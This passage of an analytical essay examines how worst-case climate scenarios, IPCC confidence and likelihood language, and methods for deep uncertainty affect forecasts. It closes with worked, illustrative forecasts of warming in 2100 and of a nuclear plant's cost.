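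The climate scientist Andrew Dessler answered in a formal comment. *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) reports 113 mentions of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in the assessment, across 98 passages. The assessment calls the scenario "very high" in 84 of those passages, "high" in six, and gives no description in the other eight, and it does not call the scenario business as usual in any of them.

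That largely answers the charge of mislabelling, but not the complaint about balance. Readers can get too gloomy a picture from correctly labelled results if most of them come from one extreme scenario. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a report saying that using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline had "created a bias towards alarm" in research on climate impacts. Dessler's count of labels cannot show whether that bias carried over into the assessment.

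Dessler also argues that implausible emissions can still lead to plausible temperatures. He ran the simple climate model FaIR with 841 combinations of settings under both SSP5-8.5 and the moderate scenario SSP2-4.5. In 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs, the world warmed more than in the median SSP5-8.5 run. If the climate is very sensitive, moderate emissions could therefore cause the warming that people associate with very high emissions, around 4°C by the end of the century by Dessler's estimate.

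The finding supports a narrower use of SSP5-8.5 than it may seem to. Half a per cent of 841 runs is about four, so the figure depends on a few extreme runs. It also concerns only the median of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather calculated a range of 3.5 to 6.2°C for that scenario, and Dessler's comparison gives almost no support to the upper half. But the chance of reaching 4°C is higher under some other plausible emissions paths. Hausfather and colleagues estimate it at about 2% by 2100 under the provisional version of the new Medium scenario, and they find that warming under the High scenario roughly matches the old RCP8.5 by 2150.

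In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, Kopp (2026), a sea-level scientist at Rutgers University, agrees that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not central scenarios. He cites probabilistic projections with a median forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100 and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. (This 0.5% is a probability for forcing across many emissions paths, whereas Dessler's is for temperature on a single path.) The same projections give a 1% chance of forcing below 2.6 watts, so Kopp judges the assessment's lowest scenario, at 1.9 watts, even less likely than its highest. Yet the proposal has no caveat for the lowest scenario, as Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) note in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*. If the aim were only to warn readers about unlikely futures, that scenario would need a caveat too.

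Kopp's main objection is that a scenario can be relevant to policy without being probable. The assessment often describes the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 3 or 4°C, regardless of when it occurs. Models run with very high emissions reach those levels sooner, which gives scientists more simulated years at those levels to study. This works only for effects that depend mainly on temperature. Sea level also depends on how long the world has been warm, so a model that reaches 4°C quickly may understate how much the sea would rise if the warming were slower.

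Dessler accepts that scientists could instead study moderate emissions in high-sensitivity models, but says that few have done so and that the assessment would need a complete revision. That is a good reason to keep the existing results, but not to keep producing more of them. Kopp thinks the sixth assessment should settle the matter through the usual peer review. But according to Pacenza and colleagues, the administration halted work on that assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the staff drafting it.

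The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026) objects that the proposal names no authors or reviewers, and that the public had only 15 days to comment on changes to a 2,000-page report. The amendment is right to stop agencies from using RCP8.5 as a baseline, but by also calling the scenario irrelevant to policy, it would discourage them from using it to test whether a dam or a power grid could withstand a worst case.

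### Catastrophes with a date

Worst cases damage a forecaster's record most when someone turns them into unconditional forecasts with a deadline. For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had passed their deadlines without the catastrophe occurring. About 43% of the 79 predictions didn't mention uncertainty.

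Rode and Fischbeck's record of 48 failures out of 48 is partly a result of what they were counting, because no one would have survived to record a prediction of global apocalypse that came true. Their collection also can't show how well people forecast lesser harms, and the climate models of the same period did fairly well on global temperature. A claim that the world has ten years to act is harder to score, because missing the deadline might commit the world to damage that arrives much later.

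Some famous failed forecasts were more specific. In December 2007, after a summer of record ice loss, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski said that his team projected an Arctic free of summer ice by 2013, and that the ice might disappear even sooner. At the September minimum in 2013, about 5 million square kilometres of ice remained. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million is left, so the forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

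In 2009 the former US vice-president Al Gore said there was a 75% chance that the Arctic would be free of ice in some summer months within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, who said he did not know where it had come from. In 2012 the physicist Peter Wadhams predicted that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016. Both forecasts assumed that the rapid losses of the 2000s would continue or speed up. The summer decline slowed soon afterwards, and later research attributed a substantial part of the earlier loss to internal variability in the climate.

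These forecasts were far outside what most models projected, so they are poor evidence against the models. The forecasts may still have reduced trust in climate scientists, because newspaper readers seldom know which forecasts other experts accepted.

### Does alarm persuade people?

People who publicise worst cases often hope to move the public to act. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire warnings could backfire. They gave 97 American students an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. Feinberg and Willer suggested that these students rejected the warning because a disaster for innocent people conflicts with this belief. But the sample was small and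 came from one university, and the effect depended on students holding that belief.

A much larger experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information about climate change the most, by 12 percentage points. Other messages did more to raise belief in climate change and support for policies, but none raised either by as much as three points. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several reduced it.

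Other results are mixed or null. In *Climate of hope or doom and gloom?* (2021), Joshua Ettinger and colleagues compared frightening and hopeful online videos and found that neither was clearly better at getting viewers to act. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that good news about emissions could make people less motivated to cut them, partly because the risk then seemed smaller.

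Single messages therefore seem to have small effects in either direction. This evidence doesn't support either the hope that fear will produce action or the claim that it reliably backfires. The tournament results also suggest that alarming forecasts spread so widely, even if they change little else, because sharing a post takes almost no effort.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a warning turns out to be wrong. The best evidence on that comes from weather. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide, over many simulated nights, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. Participants who received advice with many false alarms followed it less often and made worse decisions, though small differences in the false-alarm rate had little effect. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved compliance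 and decisions.

Unlike participants in the experiment, people cannot compare dozens of climate forecasts with outcomes in one sitting. They might forget a failed prediction after ten years, or remember only the one that a critic keeps repeating. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect false alarms to reduce credibility, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much the failed prediction of an ice-free Arctic in 2013 has damaged the credibility of climate scientists.

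### Worst cases stacked on worst cases

An analyst can produce a misleading figure even when no single assumption is extreme. Suppose the cost of flooding depends on the sum of three independent, equally uncertain and normally distributed inputs, which might represent emissions, the climate's response and the damage. To be careful, the analyst sets each input at its 95th percentile, a level it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding.

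On a normal curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. Setting all three inputs at that level puts their sum 3 × 1.645, or 4.93, of those standard deviations above its average. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3, or 1.73, times that of one input. Dividing 4.93 by 1.73 gives 2.85, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The analyst who meant to plan for a 1 in 20 event has planned for one with odds of roughly 1 in 450.

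With five inputs, the odds would be about 1 in 8,500. The analyst should set each of three inputs at only about its 83rd percentile to reach the 95th percentile of their sum. If the inputs are multiplied instead of added, the same reasoning applies to their logarithms.

The result changes if the inputs tend to be high together. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, setting all three inputs to their 95th percentiles would put the sum near its 98th percentile, and with perfect correlation the sum would also be at its 95th. Correlations in climate risk are hard to estimate, and some may be negative, as when economic damage reduces emissions. A negative correlation would make it even rarer for all the inputs to be high than if they were independent.

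The upper end of a range for SSP5-8.5 combines very high forcing with a very strong climate response. If there is a 0.5% chance of forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre and, independently, a 5% chance that the climate responds as strongly as in the top runs, the chance of both is 1 in 4,000. The chance of reaching the same temperature is somewhat higher, because other combinations could also produce it, such as slightly lower emissions and an even more sensitive climate. A study that adds a pessimistic estimate of economic damage arrives at a still less likely result, and a reader who sees only the final cost may not know how unlikely it is.

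### How a fragile estimate spread

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a very high estimate of the economic damage from climate change. Their *Nature* paper, *The economic commitment of climate change*, used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. It projected that global income by 2049 would be 19% lower than in a world without further climate change, almost regardless of future emissions. Under very high emissions, the projected loss by 2100 was around 60%.

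The estimate spread quickly. Newspapers reported annual damages of $38 trillion by mid-century. Later in 2024, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the estimate into the climate scenarios it supplies for bank stress tests. This sharply raised the network's figures for losses from physical damage.

In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained implausible swings in the 1990s. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 under very high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study understated its uncertainty because neighbouring regions do not provide independent evidence. The same problem arises when analysts score neighbouring regions' climates as separate trials.

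Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and changed their method. Their revised estimate of the loss in 2049 was 17%, and the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025.

The mid-century figure changed much less than the figure for 2100, so the retraction doesn't show that climate damage will be small. Even the corrected figure depended on a method that reviewers had not yet accepted. The original estimate was dangerous to rely on because removing one country could cut its largest figure by more than half. Users could have discovered this by leaving out each country in turn, a standard check, before building the number into other models.

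The banks were supposed to be testing themselves against severe conditions, and a high damage figure can suit that purpose. But the Potsdam figure was a central estimate, so the scenarios treated it as the expected cost of a given amount of warming. A supervisor who wanted a severe case could have stated one openly. Instead, users could not easily tell how much of the severity came from the climate and how much from errors in Uzbekistan's accounts.

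### Expected outcome, upper bound or stress test

Planners can avoid much of this confusion by deciding how they will use an extreme case. Presenting it as the expected outcome implies that milder and worse outcomes are about equally likely. That was never true of RCP8.5 or of an ice-free Arctic in 2013.

An upper bound is a level that the outcome should only rarely exceed, so its author needs to say how rarely, and for what quantity. If emissions are moderate, the median warming of SSP5-8.5 is a reasonable upper bound for temperature in 2100, since Dessler calculates that the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 200. The scenario's emissions would be a much looser bound on actual emissions. A bound that combines several worst cases may be so remote that protecting against it wastes money that could reduce more likely harms.

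A stress test shows what would fail in a given scenario. The scenario must be a coherent chain of events severe enough to expose weaknesses, but it doesn't need a precise probability. Kopp notes that designers of flood defences and bank supervisors routinely use such tests. A probability becomes necessary when the test reveals a weakness and someone has to decide how much to spend on fixing it.

A coastal city might use all three in planning one sea wall. If it expects 50 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, with an upper bound of 1.2 metres, it could build the wall for 50 centimetres and make the foundations strong enough to raise it later for 1.2 metres. It could use the IPCC's 2 metres to find out which hospitals and pumping stations would flood if the wall failed. Moving a hospital's generators upstairs may be worth the money even if a 2-metre rise is too unlikely to justify building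 a wall for it.

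## How should a forecaster state confidence?

The IPCC rates the strength of the evidence and the chance of an outcome on separate scales. It had "low confidence" in its 2-metre figure for sea-level rise and gave it no probability. Low confidence means that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree about it. A planner might misread it as meaning that such a rise is unlikely, but a poorly understood event could still be fairly probable.

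### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's current system for stating confidence. IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge confidence in the finding to be very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels.

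The second scale is for likelihood, and each term stands for a range of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of these ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. Under the note, authors also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

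Whether forecasters should state a level of confidence or a probability depends on how much they know. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should give a level of confidence. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible, and if they can estimate the whole distribution, they should publish its percentiles. They should normally give the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't state their confidence separately.

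Authors sometimes use both the likelihood and confidence scales in one finding. The philosophy paper *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* notes that, in its 2021 report, the IPCC called a climate sensitivity of 2 to 5°C very likely but had only medium confidence in the upper end of that range.

The note suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. When a finding depends on a condition, the note advises authors to rate the condition and its effect separately. For example, they could have high confidence in the warming that RCP8.5 would cause, however likely or unlikely they consider RCP8.5 itself.

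### How the scales developed

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance in 2000. At that time, confidence levels also had probability ranges. Very low confidence meant 0 to 5% and medium confidence meant 33 to 67%, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024).

In the 2007 assessment, the IPCC's three working groups still expressed uncertainty in different ways. The physical scientists mostly stated likelihood, the group on impacts used both confidence and likelihood, and the group on cutting emissions described only evidence and agreement. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies that reviewed the IPCC, recommended that all three describe evidence and agreement. It also advised authors to stop using the confidence scale to give probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. For instance, nobody could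 score a forecast that climate change has an 80% chance of "harming farming" without knowing how much harm would count.

The 2010 note therefore removed the numbers from the confidence scale. This stopped authors from attaching a precise number to a vague claim, but it also made it impossible to check whether the confidence levels were calibrated. If a third of the IPCC's medium-confidence findings turned out wrong, nobody could say whether that was too many.

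Authors working on the seventh assessment still use the 2010 note. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing that the IPCC has not formally endorsed, written for a workshop in February, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. IPCC's *Report by the Working Group II* (2026) says that the authors covering impacts have been trained in uncertainty language and have a guidance handbook.

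Miersch and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, recommend basing confidence in findings about past policies on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a stated method. Other researchers could then repeat the steps behind a confidence rating. IPCC authors may have time to try this, because governments have still not agreed when to publish the seventh assessment (AR7). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* reported on 4 December 2026 that governments had again put off discussing the timeline.

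### What authors and readers make of the words

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, studied three IPCC special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. Confidence terms had become much more common in earlier reports, and the trend continued in these. Janzwood also interviewed report authors. Some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others took confidence to be a judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

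Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were working on IPCC reports in 2018. Of the 16 physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 50% of the 26 engineers. With so few respondents, the gap could be much smaller or larger among IPCC authors as a whole.

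The experts gave more weight to evidence than to agreement when they assigned confidence. They also estimated the probability ranges they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely". These ranges only partly matched the official ones, and were wider when the term came with medium rather than high confidence. Wider ranges are a sensible response to weaker evidence, but the guidance defines "likely" as 66 to 100% whatever the confidence level.

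In one sentence included in the survey, the IPCC called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely" (a chance below 10%), with high confidence. Its 2021 report instead expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse. Readers can tell that scientists had become less sure, but not whether they still thought the chance was below 10%.

Readers without this training interpret the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries and 17 languages what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. Participants underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% will think the outcome has a 30% chance of not happening,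 at least three times what the IPCC meant.

Participants who saw "very likely" printed with its numerical range gave answers closer to the official meaning and distinguished better between the terms. The IPCC would need to add only a few characters per sentence to do this. Its summaries usually define the terms once, in a footnote.

Wording may matter even when the numbers are the same. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) object to terms such as "unlikely", which draw attention to the chance that something won't happen. "A small probability" draws attention to the chance that it will, so it is probably the better wording for a dangerous outcome.

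Government delegates also read these statements and approve each sentence of the IPCC's summaries. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes their arguments over calibrated language in 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "unequivocally" and to "dominant", which is not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany's delegates asked why it was only "virtually certain" that the land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The IPCC's authors replied that internal variability could temporarily hide the difference. Precise terms helped in the German case because the authors could explain the remaining doubt, but such terms also gave delegates who wanted to delay the summary more words to dispute.

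### One probability for everything

Forecasting tournaments avoid these problems by requiring a number. In the Good Judgment Project, participants had to give a probability for every outcome, even when they had little evidence, and the organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier rule. A forecaster who knows little gives a probability closer to 50%, or to the rate at which similar events have happened.

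Numbers also carry information that words lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse categories that intelligence analysts use, which made the forecasts less accurate. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster who would say 70% might have to say "likely" instead. If readers take that as 83%, the middle of the IPCC's range, their expected Brier score will be worse by (0.83 − 0.70)², or about 0.017.

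The best objection to stating confidence as a single probability is that it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times might put the chance of heads at 50%, and someone who has never heard of the Atlantic circulation might also answer 50% to a question about that circulation. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend the IPCC's practice of reporting confidence as well as likelihood, partly because decision-makers can use the extra information. If two policies rest on equally probable findings, it seems reasonable to prefer the one with better evidence.

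A forecaster can partly answer this objection by also saying how much the probability might change. "50%, and ten more years of measurements could take it to 20% or 80%" is more informative than "50%", because a planner can see from it that waiting might be worthwhile. But a forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time for the forecaster to learn from it, and that feedback is the main reason to trust probabilities from forecasting tournaments.

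### Possibilities without probabilities

The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010) that scientists can't reliably give probabilities for a system such as the global climate, and should instead state which outcomes are possible.

Scientists who list only outcomes they have shown to be consistent with what they know may leave out a real danger that nobody has managed to model. But if they list everything they can't rule out, they may include disasters for which there is no positive evidence. Betz therefore wants them to distinguish the two kinds of possibility. A 60-centimetre rise in sea level would belong to the first kind, and a much faster rise from a poorly understood collapse of ice cliffs might belong to the second.

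Such a list shows where knowledge is lacking and keeps poorly understood dangers in view. But it doesn't help a city decide how much to spend, since 60 centimetres and 2 metres are both possible. It also discards knowledge that scientists have. Several independent lines of evidence count against a climate sensitivity of 1.5°C, and "not yet ruled out" would be a poor summary of them.

### Decisions that hold up across many futures

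Robert Lempert, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, and others have developed methods for making choices under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on a model or on probabilities. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. They often prefer plans they can adjust later.

According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to find ways of managing water in the Colorado River basin, using a method designed for decisions under deep uncertainty. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands have used a related method. The paper argues that the usual approach, in which experts agree on a forecast before officials act on it, encourages experts to understate their uncertainty.

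The table gives an invented example for a sea wall. Each figure is the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of pounds.

| Rise by 2100 | Low wall | High wall | Low wall that can be raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 100 | 400 | 150 |
| 0.6 m | 300 | 400 | 250 |
| 1.2 m | 900 | 400 | 450 |
| 2 m, too fast to raise the wall in time | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If the city considers only the first three futures, the wall that can be raised is never more than £50 million worse than the best choice. The high wall could be £300 million worse, and the ordinary low wall £500 million worse. The wall that can be raised therefore looks safest, and the city can conclude this without estimating any probabilities.

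With the fourth future included, the adjustable wall could be £500 million worse than the best choice, so a city that wants to limit its largest possible regret would now build the high wall. It would make the same choice whether the chance of a fast 2-metre rise was 20% or one in a million. The method avoids explicit probabilities, but people still have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it zero probability.

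In *Responses to Community Comments*, a group of sea-level researchers make a related objection in reply to Lempert, Kopp and others. They accept that planners should consider unlikely events if scientists understand the processes reasonably well, but not if the processes are too poorly understood for robust quantitative projections. They would let planners use such processes to explore options, though they would require better evidence before anyone spent money on construction. This rule would prevent some waste, but it could leave a city unprepared for a danger that scientists are slow to understand.

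A rough probability would often be enough to make the decision. If the first three futures are equally likely, the high wall is cheaper on average than the adjustable wall only when the chance of a fast 2-metre rise is above about 19%. The adjustable wall is cheaper on average whether that chance is 1% or 5%, so the city doesn't need to know which is right.

### Ranges of probability with a confidence level

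Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a way to state rough probabilities that builds on the IPCC's two scales. The forecaster gives a range of probability and states how confident they are in it, and they can be more confident in a wider range. For example, a forecaster might have medium confidence that the chance of an event is below 10%, and high confidence that it is below a third.

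The IPCC's 2013 report used two levels of confidence for high values of climate sensitivity. It said with high confidence that sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves a chance of at most about a third for anything higher. It said with only medium confidence that a value above 6°C was very unlikely. The two levels are consistent because scientists can have strong evidence that the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is below about a third, and weaker evidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below a tenth.

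*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* explains how a team of authors might apply the scheme. They would start with a set of probability distributions for climate sensitivity and rank them by plausibility. If the two most plausible put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C at almost zero and just under 10%, the team could report a probability of 0 to 10% with medium confidence. Adding the next most plausible distributions would widen the range, and the team could report the wider range with high confidence.

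In the sea-wall example, suppose experts have medium confidence that the chance of a fast 2-metre rise is below 10%, and high confidence that it is below a third. The first range favours the adjustable wall, but the second extends past 19%, so it doesn't settle the choice. In Hill's theory of decisions, people should require more confidence in the beliefs they act on when more is at stake. A city could therefore use the first range for a wall it can change later, and the second for something it can't move, such as a nuclear waste store.

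The strongest criticism is that scientists don't have the distributions they would need to sort. As *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* points out, most published distributions for climate sensitivity use only part of the evidence, such as the temperature record or ancient climates, so they don't represent what anyone believes after considering all of it. Sherwood and colleagues combined the main kinds of evidence in 2020, but few others have tried, even though sensitivity is one of the best-studied quantities. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* also expresses doubt that anyone has a principled way to rank the distributions.

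Bradley and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't commit authors to this procedure, and that the IPCC used a version of it in its sixth assessment anyway. They think people resist trading precision for confidence because of an "overzealous Bayesianism", the view that rational people should always combine all their evidence into one set of probabilities.

The criticism seems to apply more to the formal procedure than to the basic idea. Authors could state a narrow and a wide range without first sorting dozens of distributions. The experts whom Kause and colleagues surveyed already did something similar when they gave wider ranges for medium confidence. However, two ranges are harder to score than one probability, and a forecaster can make the wide one almost impossible to prove wrong.

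### The chance that the model misleads

All these methods can fail if the ranges come from a model that leaves out something important. In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith warn against assuming that what happens in a model will happen in the world. They want modellers to use their judgement to say how likely a model is to mislead its users on the question at hand.

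In 2013, the IPCC gave the range containing 90% of models' temperatures only a 66% chance of containing the real one. Suppose the range has a 90% chance of containing the real temperature if the models are sound, and no chance if they are unsound. The IPCC's downgrade then implies a chance of (0.90 − 0.66) / 0.90, or 27%, that the models are unsound. But if the range would still contain the real temperature half the time when the models are unsound, the implied chance is (0.90 − 0.66) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 60%.

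The two answers show the proposal's main difficulty, which is that the number means little until someone defines what counts as misleading. The number also rests on expert judgement, with few outcomes to calibrate it. These are good reasons to treat it as rough but not to omit it, because readers who are given no figure will usually assume that the chance is zero.

### A forecast of warming in 2100

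A forecast of warming needs weights for the emissions paths, and those below are only illustrative. The 90% ranges for each path are Hausfather's.

| Emissions path | Warming in 2100 | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) | 10% |
| Medium | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) | 35% |
| Medium-to-low | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) | 40% |
| Low | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) | 15% |

The forecaster should mix the four distributions in proportion to their weights, which gives a median of about 2.6°C and a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.8°C. Taking weighted averages of the lower and upper ends separately gives a range of 1.9 to 3.5°C, which is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty about which path the world will follow.

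The next step is to widen the range for errors that the model doesn't include. Past errors offer little help in deciding how much to widen it. The old temperature projections typically missed the rate of warming by about 30%. A 30% error in the 1.2°C still to come in this forecast would be less than 0.4°C, and the range already allows for more than that. But none of those projections has been tested over a whole century.

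The forecaster therefore has to judge how much to widen the range. If they think the original range has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, a 90% range needs to extend about 1.28 times as far from the median, assuming roughly normal tails. This gives 1.3 to 4.1°C. Human-caused warming is already about 1.4°C, and the world could cool to 1.3°C only if people removed a great deal of carbon dioxide from the air, so 1.4 to 4.1°C is more sensible.

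The forecaster should also state the probability of extreme outcomes separately from the range, because readers tend to ignore whatever is outside it. Widening the range raises this forecast's probability of more than 4°C of warming in 2100 from about 3% to about 7%. Neither figure covers a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so the forecaster should mention that risk too.

A reader who disagrees with the weights might put 25% on High, 45% on Medium, 25% on Medium-to-low and 5% on Low. The median would then rise to about 2.8°C, and the chance of more than 4°C would rise from 3% to 5% before any widening. Even this large change in the weights moves the median by much less than the uncertainty within any one path.

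The forecaster should also state what would change the forecast. A median of 2.6°C implies that warming will average about 0.16°C per decade from now on. The current rate is 0.27°C per decade, which would bring the world to about 3.4°C if it continued. The forecaster could therefore promise to raise the median if the human-caused rate is still near 0.27°C per decade in 2040. Stronger evidence against a low climate sensitivity would also raise the forecast, even if emissions followed the expected path.

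### A forecast of a nuclear plant's cost

Suppose a utility's engineers estimate that a planned 2-gigawatt nuclear plant will cost $10,000 per kilowatt, or $20 billion, excluding inflation and interest. This is near the top of the range the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis gave for the next two AP1000 reactors.

The forecast depends most on whether construction goes smoothly. If the engineers finish the design before work starts and the builders make no major changes, an illustrative forecast is $26 billion, with a 90% range of $18–38 billion. If the builders have to redesign or redo substantial parts of the plant, the forecast is $54 billion, with a range of $30–100 billion.

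These ranges are invented, but the forecaster can check them against completed projects. If the two cases are equally likely, the average overrun is about 110%, and about a fifth of plants cost more than three times their budget. Both figures are close to those for past nuclear projects.

The utility's managers will probably argue that their plant is better prepared than most, because the design is complete and other builders have used it. They might put the chance of trouble at 20%. They could be right, but most planners think their own project is unusual. A cautious forecaster might estimate 35%, halfway between the managers' 20% and the record's 50%. All three figures are illustrative.

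| Chance of trouble | P50 budget | P80 budget | 90% range | Chance of more than $60bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (managers' view) | $28bn | $39bn | $18–70bn | 8% |
| 35% (halfway) | $30bn | $51bn | $19–81bn | 14% |
| 50% (matches the record) | $35bn | $59bn | $19–87bn | 19% |

Moving from the managers' view to the halfway view raises the P50 budget by only $2 billion but the P80 budget by $12 billion. Someone who asked only for a central estimate could easily conclude that the disagreement hardly mattered. On the halfway view, the plant has about an 8% chance of staying within the original $20 billion.

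The forecaster doesn't need to widen the range as much for a nuclear plant as for the climate, because the record of finished plants already includes past surprises. The remaining danger is that the new plant differs from all of them. The forecaster should separately state two tail risks, the 14% chance that the cost will triple and the chance that the utility will never finish the plant. An abandoned plant has no final cost, so a study of finished plants leaves it out. In 2017, for example, two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of AP1000 reactors after spending about $9 billion.

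This forecast can change much sooner than the one for 2100. Suppose the project is a year behind schedule after two years of construction, and that this happens to 80% of troubled projects and 30% of smooth ones (again, illustrative figures). The chance of trouble then rises from 35% to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.195), or 59%, and the P80 budget rises from $51 billion to about $63 billion. The utility could decide before construction starts that a delay this long will trigger an independent review, so that the review happens while the utility can still stop the project without losing most of the money.
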